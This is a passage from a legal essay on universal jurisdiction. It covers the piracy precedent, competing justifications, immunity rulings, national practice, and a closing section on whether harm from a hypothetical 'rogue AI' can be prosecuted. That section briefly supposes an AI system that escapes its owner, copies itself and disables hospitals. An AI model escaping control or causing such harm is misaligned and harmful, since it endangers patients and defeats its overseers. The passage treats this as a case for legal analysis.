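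De Wilde thinks Luban chose this ancestry of the label "enemy of all mankind" for philosophical rather than historical reasons. He points out that rulers have also used the label against their opponents, with deadlier results. A rule about courts also needs more support than Locke's argument, which explains when people may resist a ruler. A right to resist a tyrant at home does not give a foreign judge the power to try him.

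Piracy therefore fails as a precedent for the wider rule. Kontorovich's evidence about licences and robbery shows that a belief in piracy's unique evil was not why states let every court try it, and Luban's reply does not restore the link between piracy and crimes by officials. A country that tries a torturer under the Torture Convention does not need the comparison, because it can rely on the treaty. The failure matters most for genocide and crimes against humanity, where supporters of universal jurisdiction claim a rule of customary law. They need to show that states accept such trials today, and to give a better reason why states should.

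### Four reasons, tested on a new crime

Lawyers have offered four main reasons for letting any state try a crime. These reasons overlap for piracy, so the choice between them seldom mattered before 1945, but they lead to different conclusions about other crimes.

| Reason | What to ask about a new crime | Who may try whom |
|---|---|---|
| The act happens outside every state | Did it take place where no state has territorial authority? | Any state may try people for what they did there. Crimes on land stay with states that have an ordinary link. |
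| It threatens all states alike | Does it put the people, property or trade of most states at risk? | Any state may try the offenders, whether private people or officials. A massacre that threatens only one country's people does not qualify. |
| It is exceptionally grave | Is it among the worst things people do to one another? | Any state may try anyone, even if the whole crime took place in one village and the home state objects. |
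| The trying state acts as trustee for the international community | Was the act already a crime under customary international law, binding on everyone, when the accused did it? | Any state may try anyone for it if the country where it happened is unwilling or unable to do so. |

The argument from place explains why a warship may arrest pirates at sea without invading anyone's territory. It explains less well why any state may then try them, because the flag state can already try crimes aboard its ships. It also implies that any state could try an ordinary murder at sea, which the Supreme Court denied in *Furlong*. Kontorovich adds that states do too little to police the oceans because each hopes that another will pay for it, and that giving jurisdiction to still more states, with even less at stake, is unlikely to help.

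If universal jurisdiction rests on a threat to all states, a prosecuting country has a reason to spend its own money. But that justification would also cover drug trafficking, which harms many countries and which courts in Italy and the United States have refused to treat as a universal crime. It may also leave out a government that tortures only its own citizens, which supporters of the modern rule want to cover, because such a government may pose no material threat to anyone abroad. One can answer that such cruelty threatens the peace or offends people everywhere, but that makes the gravity of the crime the test.

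Kontorovich suggests combining the two ideas in a more modest form of universal jurisdiction, reserved for people whom no state protects and whose victims come from many countries, making it hard to decide which state should prosecute first. His examples are terrorist groups without clear ties to a government and militias in collapsed states, such as Somalia in the early 1990s. Serving officials could not meet these conditions, no matter how many people they had killed.

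The gravity of the crime is the justification closest to what judges say, and it explains why officials are not exempt, but nobody has found a way to measure it. Courts ask whether a crime shocks the conscience or provokes universal abhorrence, and some have used piracy as the standard. In 1982 an American court found that the alleged misconduct of a bankruptcy judge was not "in the same league with piracy on the high seas". According to Kontorovich, crimes have been added to the list of those subject to universal jurisdiction, but none has been removed. Gravity also shows only that someone should punish the offender, not why a court in Lisbon should do so rather than an international tribunal, or why anyone should act before the offender's own country is ready.

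### The state as trustee

The idea of a trustee is an attempt to answer that last question, and Boe (2025) develops it for core international crimes in *Universal Jurisdiction as Vicarious Jurisdiction*. Courts have long described themselves as agents of the international community, as the Israeli judges did in *Eichmann*. Boe asks what would follow if courts took that description seriously.

Boe argues that the right to punish crimes under universal jurisdiction belongs to the international community and that a national court borrows it, whereas the traditional view treats universal jurisdiction as one more way for a state to extend its own criminal law abroad. Some legal systems already let one state borrow another's authority in a similar way. If a suspect cannot be extradited, or the country where the crime took place has no working courts, the state that holds him may try the case on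 that country's behalf. The court uses its own judges and procedure, but its authority to punish comes from another legal order.

On Boe's account, a state cannot create a new universal crime alone, even if it thinks the whole world would benefit, because it can borrow only a power that the international community already has. Boe limits that power to crimes that customary law recognised when the accused acted. The crimes must also breach norms that states may not set aside and have a duty to all other states to respect. He excludes crimes that exist only by treaty. A hijacker may still face trial under the Hague Convention, but the court is then using a power that the treaty's members gave one another.

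The account also answers two common complaints about these trials. A government that is unwilling or unable to prosecute cannot complain that a foreign court is imposing foreign law, because the same international norm binds both countries. That norm already applied to the accused at home, so he cannot claim to be surprised by the law of a country he had never visited.

Boe thinks a trustee also has duties. A court in Koblenz, Germany, convicted two former members of the Syrian secret service of crimes against humanity. During the trial, Syrian journalists asked to use the court's translation system. The judges refused, saying that German law required proceedings in German and that it was not their job to make sure the journalists could follow. In August 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ordered them to give the journalists access. It pointed out that Germany had jurisdiction only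 because the crimes affected the international community. The Koblenz court later provided Arabic interpretation of its verdicts for people in the courtroom.

Boe's theory explains better than the other three why a particular national court may act and what limits it should observe. It helps much less in deciding whether a new crime belongs on the list, because it assumes that customary law has already put the crime there. Anyone who wants to add a crime must still persuade states to accept it, probably by appealing to its gravity or to a common threat.

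The international community did not appoint a trustee in the way that a person appoints a lawyer. Critics of similar theories have called this community a nebulous entity. Boe replies that the court represents a body of law with identifiable rules, rather than anybody's vague interests. This reduces the room for abuse, but states still choose which cases to bring, and a powerful country can act as a trustee more easily than a weak one.

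### The danger of the name

The German jurist Carl Schmitt made a harsher version of this complaint in 1932. In *The Concept of the Political*, he argued that only particular states wage war, never humanity, and that states claiming to fight for humanity deny that their enemy is human. According to de Wilde, Schmitt feared that such wars would have no legal limits and would end in extermination, and cited Bacon's view of the native peoples of the Americas.

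Schmitt's conduct makes him an uncomfortable authority. In 1934 he defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial, writing that the Führer's act was itself "the highest form of justice". As de Wilde notes, the Nazis killed in the name of the people, not of humanity. Schmitt's warning is still sound, but it applies to any cause that seems important enough to make a trial unnecessary.

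De Wilde finds the clearest example in the French Revolution, drawing on the historian Dan Edelstein. Jacobin deputies treated Louis XVI as an enemy of the human race who had broken the laws of nature and so could be punished outside ordinary law. They applied the same reasoning to his supporters, and later to almost anyone they suspected of subversion, whom they called "enemies of the people". A law of June 1794 denied these defendants a lawyer, required jurors to follow their consciences, and allowed them to convict on "moral evidence" without hearing witnesses. Because the accused still got a hearing of a kind, de Wilde worries about parallel systems of justice as well as open outlawry.

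He sees the same pattern after the attacks of 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush called terrorists "enemies of humanity", and some scholars welcomed the comparison with pirates because it might let any state put terrorists on trial. John Yoo, a lawyer in Bush's Justice Department, instead used the comparison to argue that suspected terrorists fell outside the laws of war, saying that pirates and slave traders had been so bad that the law did not protect them. The government held suspects indefinitely at Guantánamo Bay and planned to try them before military commissions.

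Luban agrees that the label is poisonous when politicians use it. But he accepts it in court provided the trial is fair, and he argues that a fair trial does the opposite of dehumanizing someone. Calling a person to account treats him as a human being responsible for what he did, whereas nobody puts a monster or a wild animal on trial. Luban most wants to keep the idea behind the phrase, that some crimes are so terrible that they concern people far away.

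De Wilde answers that criminal law can do without the phrase "enemy of all mankind", as the Nuremberg judges did. At the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, he and Luban found it only in a quotation from *Filártiga* and in one judge's separate opinion of 2003. Germany's code of international crimes, which the Koblenz court applied, simply defines the offences it covers. Luban concedes that lawyers do not need the phrase. That largely settles the argument about courtrooms, because a phrase with this history should have some use to justify the risk. A fair trial limits the damage the phrase can do only if the accused gets one, and the Jacobins and Yoo invoked enemies of humanity to explain why ordinary protections did not apply.

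## How a universal jurisdiction case is brought today and where it stops

Most complaints under universal jurisdiction never reach a trial. Langer (2011), in *The Diplomacy of Universal Jurisdiction*, counted 1,051 possible defendants in complaints made since Eichmann's trial. Courts had tried fewer than 3% of them, in 32 proceedings. A case can fail because parliament has passed no suitable law, the suspect has left the country, a prosecutor or government refuses to let it proceed, or the evidence is too weak.

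### The law and the complaint

A court usually needs a national statute before it can try a foreigner for a crime committed abroad, even if a treaty obliges its government to act. Hissène Habré took power in Chad in 1982 and fled to Senegal when rebels overthrew him in 1990. In January 2000, Chadian victims filed a complaint against him in Dakar, and an investigating judge charged him with offences including torture. The Torture Convention had bound Senegal since 1987, but its parliament had never passed the law the convention requires to let courts try foreigners for torture committed abroad. Two Senegalese courts therefore ruled, in July 2000 and March 2001, that they had no jurisdiction. Senegal did not pass the law until 2007, according to *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2012), the International Court of Justice's judgment in a dispute that Belgium later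 brought over Habré.

Police rarely discover these crimes themselves, because most of the witnesses and documents are abroad. Victims and campaign groups often collect the first evidence. Urschel (2026) argues in *How Civil Society Can Help Unlock More Universal Jurisdiction Cases* that such groups enable national authorities to investigate by handing over detailed evidence.

Prosecutors have to prove every part of the crime's legal definition, which can be harder than proving that something terrible happened. In 2017 British police charged Agnes Reeves Taylor, the former wife of the Liberian leader Charles Taylor, with torture during Liberia's civil war. She denied it. The legal definition of torture requires an official's involvement, and Charles Taylor's forces were still rebels at the time. The UK Supreme Court ruled in November 2019 that rebels can count as officials if they exercise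 the functions of a government over the people in their territory. The next month a judge dismissed the charges because prosecutors could not show that the rebels had governed the places in question at the time of the alleged crimes.

### Where the suspect has to be

Many countries require the suspect to be present, but at different stages of a case. The American torture statute covers a foreigner only if he is in the United States. German prosecutors may investigate people who have never set foot in Germany, and in 2018 they obtained a warrant for Jamil Hassan, then the head of Syrian air force intelligence. But a German court will not try him in his absence. A French court tried him in his absence in 2024 and convicted him and two other Syrian officials over the deaths of a father and son. The victims were dual French and Syrian citizens, so France did not need universal jurisdiction.

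Some laws require more than the accused's presence in the country. Britain can try anyone for torture committed abroad, but its International Criminal Court Act of 2001 covered genocide committed abroad only if the accused was a British national or resident.

Under a presence requirement, a suspect can often stop the case by leaving the country. At the end of 2024 a Brazilian judge ordered police to investigate an Israeli soldier, who was on holiday in Brazil, over the demolition of homes in Gaza. The soldier left within days, and Israel's foreign ministry said it had helped him. If Portugal could try the engineer in the earlier example, it would have to act while she was still there on holiday.

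Belgium tried to do without the requirement that the suspect be in the country. A law of 1993, which parliament widened in 1999, let Belgian judges investigate war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide committed anywhere. In 2001 survivors of the 1982 massacre in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut filed a complaint against Ariel Sharon, who had been Israel's defence minister during the massacre and was now prime minister. A Brussels appeals court stopped the case in June 2002 because Sharon was not in Belgium. Belgium's highest court overturned that ruling in February 2003, but held that Sharon was immune for as long as he remained prime minister.

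### The prosecutor and the countries with closer links

In most countries, public prosecutors decide whether a case goes ahead, and *Comparing Universal Jurisdiction in Europe and in Latin America* notes that their discretion varies between states. In Britain, a prosecution for torture also needs the consent of the Attorney General, who is a member of the government.

Private complainants in Britain could once get around a reluctant prosecutor by asking a magistrate for an arrest warrant. In December 2009 lawyers for Palestinian victims obtained one for Tzipi Livni, who had been Israel's foreign minister during the war in Gaza the previous winter, but she was not in the country. Israel protested, and in 2011 Parliament made such warrants require the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. When Livni visited London that October, the Director refused consent because the Foreign Office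 had certified her trip as a special mission, which gave her temporary immunity.

A prosecutor may also decline the case because a country with a closer link to the crime is dealing with it. Lawyers call this subsidiarity, and it gives that country a way to block a foreign trial.

In November 2004 an American human rights group and four Iraqis filed a complaint in Germany against Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, over the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The German federal prosecutor rejected it in February 2005, two days before Rumsfeld was due to speak in Munich. He said the United States had the first right to prosecute and he saw no sign that it was failing to do so. His test was whether the United States was investigating the events as a whole, rather than the particular people named in the complaint, so a government could protect its leaders by trying their subordinates.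 American courts-martial did convict several soldiers over Abu Ghraib, but no American prosecutor charged Rumsfeld or any other senior official.

### Immunity

Serving heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have complete immunity from criminal trial in other countries. After leaving office, they keep immunity only for their official acts. The leading judgment is the International Court of Justice's *Arrest Warrant of 11 April 2000* (2002).

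On 11 April 2000, a Brussels judge issued a warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It accused him of war crimes and crimes against humanity over speeches in 1998 that had allegedly incited attacks on Tutsis. Belgium circulated the warrant through Interpol, and Congo sued at the International Court of Justice that October. Yerodia soon lost his post, and Belgium argued that this left nothing to decide. The court disagreed because Congo still wanted the warrant cancelled.

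The court ruled by thirteen votes to three that Belgium had violated Yerodia's immunity. It reasoned that a foreign minister has to travel, and that even the risk of arrest could deter him from doing so. His immunity therefore covers private as well as official acts, including acts from before he took office. Belgium argued for an exception for war crimes and crimes against humanity, but the judges reviewed national laws, decisions such as *Pinochet* and the rules of international tribunals, and found no such exception for serving ministers in national courts. Although nobody had arrested Yerodia and the warrant exempted official visits to Belgium, the court held that issuing it was unlawful. By ten votes to six, it ordered Belgium to cancel the warrant.

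The court insisted that immunity does not mean impunity. A minister's own country can try him or waive his immunity, and an international court with jurisdiction can try him. After he leaves office, a foreign court can try him for what he did before or after his term, and for private acts during it.

Christine Van den Wyngaert, the judge Belgium had appointed for the case, dissented, arguing that a country's unwillingness to prosecute its own minister is the problem universal jurisdiction is meant to solve. She also objected that the court had not said whether war crimes could count as official acts. If they could, a former minister would remain immune for the crimes he was most likely to have committed. She predicted that other ministers would claim the same protection, since they travel too. In 2004 a London magistrate extended that protection to Israel's defence minister, Shaul Mofaz,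 refusing a warrant for him because his job resembled a foreign minister's.

The outcome of a case can still depend on whether the accused is a serving or former leader. In 2023, French judges issued a warrant for President Bashar al-Assad of Syria over chemical attacks in 2013. France's highest court annulled it in July 2025 because Assad had been in office when the judges signed it. By then he had lost power and fled to Russia, so French judges could issue a new warrant, and they did so within days.

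This kind of immunity would not protect the engineer in the earlier example, because she worked for a company. Her case would more likely stop because a prosecutor preferred to leave it to Kenya or Canada.

### The judges' disagreement about universal jurisdiction

Congo at first also argued that Belgium had no jurisdiction over Yerodia, but it later dropped the argument. The court therefore did not rule on that question, though several judges gave their views on it.

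Gilbert Guillaume, the court's president, accepted universal jurisdiction only for piracy and, if the suspect is present, for treaty crimes. Francisco Rezek thought a national court needs some link to the case, and Raymond Ranjeva believed custom recognised universal jurisdiction only over piracy. Abdul Koroma, by contrast, thought it applied to war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. Van den Wyngaert thought international law permits states to investigate such crimes even when the suspect is abroad, and encourages them to.

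In a joint opinion, Rosalyn Higgins, Pieter Kooijmans and Thomas Buergenthal found no established practice of pursuing absent suspects who have no connection with the prosecuting state, but also no general belief that doing so was illegal. They concluded that the warrant would have been lawful if Yerodia had not been a minister. As safeguards, they said that the prosecuting state should first offer the case to the suspect's own country and that the prosecutor must be independent of the government.

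The disagreement repeats the one over the *Lotus* case. The joint opinion looked for a rule prohibiting Belgium's action, whereas Guillaume looked for one permitting it. Five judges broadly favoured Belgium's jurisdiction and three opposed it, but separate opinions are not binding, and the court has still not settled the question.

### Arrest, extradition and the Habré case

A case can stop because nobody carries out the arrest warrant. In September 2005 a London magistrate issued one for Doron Almog, a retired Israeli general, over the destruction of houses in Gaza. Someone warned Almog as his plane landed at Heathrow, and he stayed on board. The police did not try to board, and he flew back to Israel.

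If the suspect is in another country, that country's courts and government decide whether to hand him over. Belgium asked Senegal to extradite Habré in September 2005, after complaints by Chadian victims, some of whom had become Belgian citizens. A court in Dakar refused that November because it considered a former head of state permanently immune for his official acts. Senegal then referred the matter to the African Union, which in July 2006 asked it to try Habré "on behalf of Africa". Senegal agreed but said it could not afford the trial without foreign money, and Belgium sued Senegal in 2009.

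In July 2012, the International Court of Justice ruled in a case brought by Belgium that Senegal had broken the Torture Convention. Belgium did not have to show that it was specially affected, because all parties to the convention share an interest in denying torturers refuge, and any of them can hold another to its obligations.

The court also held that the extradite-or-prosecute duty requires a state to start an inquiry as soon as it has reason to suspect someone on its territory. Senegal should have done so by 2000 at the latest, and questioning Habré to confirm his identity was not enough. A state must prosecute the suspect unless it opts to extradite him, which releases it from that obligation. Senegal's lack of money, its own laws and the African Union's involvement did not excuse its delay.

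The duty covers only torture committed after the convention took effect for Senegal, in June 1987, though Senegal was free to prosecute earlier acts. The judges did not decide whether customary international law imposes a similar duty for crimes against humanity, because Belgium had not raised that claim with Senegal before suing. One judge, Ronny Abraham, wrote separately that no such duty exists when the state has no link to the crime. If he is right, such a state may release a suspect it finds on its territory unless a treaty forbids it.

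Senegal and the African Union set up a special court in Dakar, which sentenced Habré to life imprisonment in 2016. He died in 2021. The ruling in The Hague helped, but the sentence came sixteen years after the first complaint, and the victims had needed another government to take up their case.

### The trial

Finnish judges travelled to Liberia and Sierra Leone to hear witnesses against Gibril Massaquoi, a former rebel commander who had settled in Finland. They acquitted him in 2022 because they doubted he had been in Liberia at the time of the crimes, and an appeals court agreed in 2024.

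In the United States, a jury in Denver convicted Michael Sang Correa of torture in April 2025, making him the first foreigner convicted under a statute Congress passed in 1994. He had belonged to a Gambian army unit that tortured people suspected of plotting a coup in 2006. He came to America in 2016 and stayed after his visa expired. Immigration officers arrested him in 2019, and prosecutors charged him in 2020. A judge sentenced him to sixty-seven and a half years in prison.

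Yuri Harauski's case took almost as long. He had served in a special police unit in Belarus, and after seeking asylum in Switzerland he said publicly that he had helped abduct three men who disappeared in 1999. TRIAL International, a Geneva organisation that supports victims of international crimes, describes in *Belarus* how it began the case in 2021 with two other groups and relatives of two of the men. A district court acquitted Harauski in 2023 because it doubted his account.

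On 26 October 2026, the Cantonal Court of St. Gallen overturned part of that verdict and convicted Harauski of the enforced disappearance of the businessman Anatoly Krasouski, whom state agents had seized and whose fate the authorities then concealed. The court found that Harauski had also taken part in the abductions of the politicians Yury Zakharenka and Viktar Hanchar, but it upheld his acquittals on those charges for legal reasons. It gave him a suspended sentence of two years, taking into account his confession and public apology. TRIAL International hopes that the judgment will help investigators pursue those who gave the orders. That will be much harder, because few suspects confess publicly as Harauski did on television.

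### How Belgium and Spain retreated

Governments can also change the law while cases are under way. In 2001, in the first trial under Belgium's 1993 law, a Brussels jury convicted four Rwandans living in Belgium of helping in the 1994 genocide. That trial caused little diplomatic trouble, but later complaints accused far more powerful people, including Sharon, Fidel Castro of Cuba, former US president George H. W. Bush and Tommy Franks, the American general who had led the invasion of Iraq.

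In June 2003 Rumsfeld warned that American officials might stop attending NATO meetings in Brussels and said the United States would withhold money for the alliance's new headquarters there. Belgium repealed the law in August. The replacement generally requires the suspect to be Belgian or live in Belgium, or the victim to be Belgian or to have lived there for at least three years. Only the federal prosecutor can start a case that rests on a treaty duty alone. In September Belgium's highest court ended the cases against Sharon and Bush. The case against Habré survived because some of the victims were Belgian.

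Spain's 1985 law required no link to Spain, so a Spanish judge could request Pinochet's extradition. In 2005 a Spanish court convicted Adolfo Scilingo, a former Argentine naval officer who had come to Spain voluntarily to testify about prisoners thrown from aircraft. In January 2009 another judge opened an investigation of Israeli officials over a bombing in Gaza that had killed a Hamas leader and fourteen other people. Israel objected. By the end of the year, a higher court had closed the case in deference to Israel's own inquiries, and parliament had amended the law to require the suspect's presence, a Spanish victim or another relevant link.

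China brought about a second change after a Spanish court ordered the arrest of former president Jiang Zemin and other retired Chinese leaders over alleged crimes in Tibet. In March 2014 Spain's parliament limited cases of genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes to suspects who were Spanish, lived in Spain, or were in Spain after the government had refused to extradite them. Cases against Chinese officials ended in 2015, which a 2017 article in Ethics & International Affairs attributes to persistent Chinese pressure.

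Langer (2015), in *Universal Jurisdiction is Not Disappearing*, argued that the purpose of universal jurisdiction had changed, although many lawyers had concluded that the practice was dying. Belgium and Spain had acted as a "global enforcer", pursuing grave crimes wherever they happened. Under the approach that replaced this, which he calls "no safe haven", countries aim only to avoid becoming a refuge for people who committed such crimes elsewhere. Langer and Eason (2019), in *The Quiet Expansion of Universal Jurisdiction*, supported this with a worldwide survey of complaints between 1961 and 2017. They found that trials had become more frequent and spread to more countries, even though Belgium and Spain had retreated. Ahdab, in *The Rebirth of Universal Jurisdiction*, traces much of the later growth to the war in Syria.

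### The record in 2025

TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026* (2026), published with five partner organisations, reports 34 new cases and 23 convictions in 2025 across the twenty countries it covers. The total number of cases is less certain. TRIAL International gives 86 on a page it amended in late April, while FIDH, one of the partners, still gives 91 in its announcement, *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026).

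These figures overstate the use of universal jurisdiction because they include cases based on the nationality of the suspect or the victim. For example, a Swedish court convicted a Swedish citizen who had joined Islamic State. This was the first conviction for genocide by transferring children to another group, and one of the year's landmarks. But the figures leave out confidential investigations, which may be numerous.

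Most of the figures fell, although TRIAL International describes them as rising every year. For 2024, ECCHR's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2025* (2025) counted 36 new cases and 27 convictions, and FIDH's *Universal jurisdiction annual review* (2025) gives a total of 95 cases. A drop of a few cases in one year means little, but it is not evidence of growth. Only the number of countries rose, from sixteen to twenty. Kosovo, Peru, Poland and Türkiye took their first steps towards such cases in 2025, and Portugal had begun prosecuting international crimes committed abroad the year before.

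### Whether states act for the world or for themselves

In his 2019 article, Kontorovich argues that states use universal jurisdiction over atrocities mainly to protect their own interests, as he thinks they did with piracy. He reviewed the European prosecutions of the previous five years and found that, apart from a few older cases about Rwanda and Yugoslavia, every defendant was a migrant who had sought asylum or residence in the prosecuting country.

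Kontorovich thinks this is because Europe has made such people hard to remove. The international rule of *non-refoulement* forbids a state to return anyone to a country where he is likely to face persecution. European courts also block extradition if the suspect would not get a fair trial. The worse a man's crimes, the more likely he is to face revenge at home, and the stronger his claim to stay. A government that can't remove him but won't tolerate his presence has a reason to put him on trial. Kontorovich adds that prosecutions may deter other war criminals from coming.

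Several recent cases fit this account well. Harauski, for example, was an asylum seeker. In March 2025 a Finnish court gave a life sentence to Voislav Torden, a Russian who had fought in eastern Ukraine in 2014. *Eurojust and Genocide Prosecution Network Mark 2026 EU Day Against Impunity* (Riehle, 2026) calls this a landmark conviction under universal jurisdiction. Ukraine had wanted to try Torden itself, but Finland's Supreme Court refused to extradite him because of conditions in Ukrainian prisons.

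Correa's case fits less well. He was already in immigration custody and facing removal when American prosecutors charged him, and deporting him would have cost far less than a trial. Argentina is a clearer exception. In February 2025 a court in Buenos Aires ordered the arrest of Myanmar's military ruler, Min Aung Hlaing, and other leaders over crimes against the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority. None of them had moved to Argentina, and it is hard to see what the country stood to gain. These cases also count against Kontorovich's prediction that prosecutions would stay in the European countries that attract migrants.

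A domestic interest in prosecuting may not be enough to bring a case to trial quickly, as happened in Britain. In 2017 the High Court refused to send five genocide suspects back to Rwanda because they might not get a fair trial, and Kontorovich notes that the judges thought this made a British prosecution urgent. Police then investigated for seven years. Prosecutors brought their first charges in September 2026, against one of the five, Vincent Brown, according to *First charges brought in UK for Rwanda genocide* (2026). He faces one count of being an ancillary to genocide and six of aiding crimes against humanity, and has yet to stand trial.

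The British government has had many other chances to prosecute. According to figures Kontorovich cites, the Home Office was rejecting about a hundred citizenship applications a year because credible information linked the applicants to war crimes. Yet convictions are very rare, the best known being that of Faryadi Zardad, an Afghan militia commander, in 2005. *Inertia* (2026), a podcast episode with the director of the human rights group Redress, sums up the British attitude as "We are not really interested in doing international trials in this country."

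The evidence for Kontorovich's theory also has a problem. If the law requires a suspect to be present or resident, nearly everyone on trial will be a visitor or a migrant, so the pattern he found would appear even if prosecutors cared only about justice. A better test is what states do when they have a choice. Governments rarely pay for trials that bring them no benefit, but some judges and prosecutors pursue absent suspects anyway, usually because victims have asked them to. His theory therefore explains convictions better than it explains warrants for absent suspects.

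### Whose nationals stand trial

Most defendants come from countries that have little power to retaliate or whose governments have fallen. In Langer's first count, 24 of the 32 trials concerned Nazis, Rwandans or people from the former Yugoslavia. *Coming to a Courtroom Near You* (2026) reports that 52.9% of the cases between 2008 and 2017 involved African defendants. Since then, many of the accused have been Syrian. According to the same article, the absence of Western defendants encourages accusations of neocolonialism, particularly because Western states bring so many of the cases.

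Complaints against Americans, Israelis and Chinese have also been common, but have generally ended before trial. Some failed for good legal reasons. Sharon and Mofaz were serving ministers, and the same rule protected them and Yerodia. The changes to Belgian and Spanish law are harder to defend on legal grounds, because they followed threats that Rwanda or Chad could not have made.

Torden's conviction shows that a national of a powerful state can stand trial. But he was not a Russian official, and Finland's relations with Moscow had already collapsed after the invasion of Ukraine, so Finland had little to lose diplomatically by trying him.

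TRIAL International found that states gave little priority in 2025 to cases about Israel's military operation in Gaza, although a few took initial steps. In July Belgian police questioned and released two Israeli soldiers who were visiting a music festival, and prosecutors passed the complaint against them to the International Criminal Court. In November Turkish prosecutors announced warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, and 36 other people. Under the *Arrest Warrant* judgment, Netanyahu was immune from the Turkish warrant while he held that office.

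## Whether harm done by a rogue AI is a crime any state may try

Courts have tried only human beings under universal jurisdiction. If a rogue AI shuts down hospitals, software has done the damage, and the people who built it may not have intended it. A prosecutor would therefore need to determine who can be charged and which crime, if any, has been committed.

### Whether the AI could be the accused

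Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that where existing law addresses the status of AI systems, it classes them as objects, which have neither rights nor duties. When an object does harm, courts normally look for a person responsible for the harm. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, lets the court try only human beings. Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem (2026), in *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes*, point out that this excludes companies as well as AI.

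*Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) reports that most scholars think an AI cannot itself be criminally liable. Criminal liability generally requires a mental element, such as intent or recklessness, and AI as people usually understand it lacks the awareness needed to intend anything. Punishment also presupposes someone who can suffer from it or feel guilt. In 2019 a UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons advised that humans must remain responsible for decisions about using them, because accountability cannot pass to machines.

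Objects sometimes appear as defendants in case names. American courts have decided *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) and, in 1941, a case against packages of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness". Naming the object lets a court decide what happens to property within its jurisdiction when the owner is absent or unknown. Alexander and colleagues explain that the wine itself was not accused of wrongdoing. The courts that confiscated slave ships without punishing their crews used a comparable power. A judge might similarly order the seizure of the servers a rogue AI runs on, but only if those servers were in the judge's own country.

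The best-known argument for prosecuting machines is Hallevy's *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). Hallevy contends that if an AI meets every element of an offence, including the mental ones, nothing should prevent a conviction. He sees no substantive legal difference between an AI and a company, and some legal systems already let courts convict companies. Ying Hu (2019) made a narrower case. She would consider a robot liable only if it can make significant moral decisions, can communicate them to people, and is allowed to act without immediate human supervision.

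Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, take this argument seriously but reject it. They begin with Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program received $100 in bitcoin a week to spend in an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and Swiss police seized the program and its purchases. The people behind that program were easy to find. But Abbott and Sarch also imagine a program that is supposed to buy supplies for student rooms and learns to buy Ecstasy, in a way its developers could not reasonably have foreseen.

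In *'Hard AI crime'*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) use that term for cases where a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no identifiable person has acted with criminal guilt. Their example is a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts.

Abbott and Sarch accept that punishing AI in such cases could deter some harm and express public condemnation. But they think the drawbacks would be too great, because the law would have to change radically and some of the punishment could fall on innocent people. They would rather make modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people and perhaps widen civil liability, so that victims can claim compensation.

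Universal jurisdiction cannot help with a hard AI crime. It lets more courts hear a case, but none of them would have anyone to convict. It could matter only if a person connected with the system had a guilty mind and the harm amounted to one of the few crimes that any state may try.

### Fitting the harm to a crime

The ICC's Office of the Prosecutor has published the most detailed official guidance on these crimes when they are committed by computer. It released its *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* in March 2025 and the final version on 3 December. The American Society of International Law calls the final policy the first major response by an international prosecuting authority to the effect of new technologies on its work.

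The policy's central claim is that the Rome Statute applies whatever technology a criminal uses. According to the draft, there is no meaningful legal difference between killing people with bullets and with a cyber operation, as long as the prosecution can prove causation. The policy does not bind judges, and when the draft appeared the ICC had not dealt with such a case in any detail. More than a hundred states have taken a position on how international law applies online, counting joint regional statements, but Wilmshurst and colleagues found that only Austria's mentioned international criminal law. The policy is still useful to national courts because many countries have put the Rome Statute's definitions into their own law.

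It also excludes much of the damage a rogue AI might do. Fraud and unauthorised access to a computer are ordinary cybercrimes, which the ICC cannot try. They can be a step towards an international crime, but the prosecution must then prove every element of that crime.

**Piracy** is the oldest universal crime and the one that fits a rogue AI least well. It generally means an attack by the people on one private ship against another ship on the high seas. The Kenyan hospitals in the invented case are on land, and the software that disabled them was running in Brazil. If the AI had taken over a tanker's steering in mid-ocean, that would not be piracy either, because only one ship would be involved. If it then rammed the tanker into a ferry, there would be two ships, but the tanker's crew would be victims rather than attackers. Someone who steered the tanker remotely might count as its crew,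 but the AI would then be that person's weapon and not a rogue AI.

**War crimes** require an armed conflict that played a substantial part in the crime, for example in the decision to commit it or the way it was done. Kenya is at peace in the invented case, so the patients' deaths cannot be war crimes. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor thinks cyber operations alone could in principle start an armed conflict. But the parties to an armed conflict are states or organised armed groups, and an AI system that has escaped its owner is not fighting for either.

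Harm done by a rogue AI comes closer to being a crime any state may try if a war is already under way. Many war crimes require an "attack", which the law of war defines as an act of violence. Wilmshurst and colleagues report growing acceptance that a cyber operation qualifies if it causes death, injury or physical damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross includes foreseeable indirect effects, such as the deaths of intensive-care patients after an attack on the power grid cuts off a hospital's electricity. States still disagree about whether an operation that only deletes data or stops a system from working is an attack.

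The prosecutor's draft adds that intentionally using a destructive worm, a program that spreads by itself, may amount to an attack on civilians if it harms many kinds of computers indiscriminately. The 2017 NotPetya program was apparently aimed at Ukrainian banks, airports and energy companies, but it spread to more than 2,300 organisations in over 100 countries. The draft's reasoning could also apply to an AI system that copies itself.

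However, someone has to intend the attack. Wilmshurst and colleagues consider an AI system that starts a harmful operation although none of its operators meant to use violence, and ask whether this would be an "attack", since nobody carried it out deliberately. If not, hospital deaths caused by a rogue AI might not be war crimes even during a war.

**Crimes against humanity** are a better fit, because private people can commit them, even in peacetime. The accused must commit a listed act, such as murder, as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, and must know about that attack. The draft says that a person can commit murder by hacking a hospital or power grid if he intends to kill or is aware that people will die in the ordinary course of events. A few deaths can be enough if they are part of a wider attack. An AI system that disabled hospitals across a country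 could do harm on the necessary scale.

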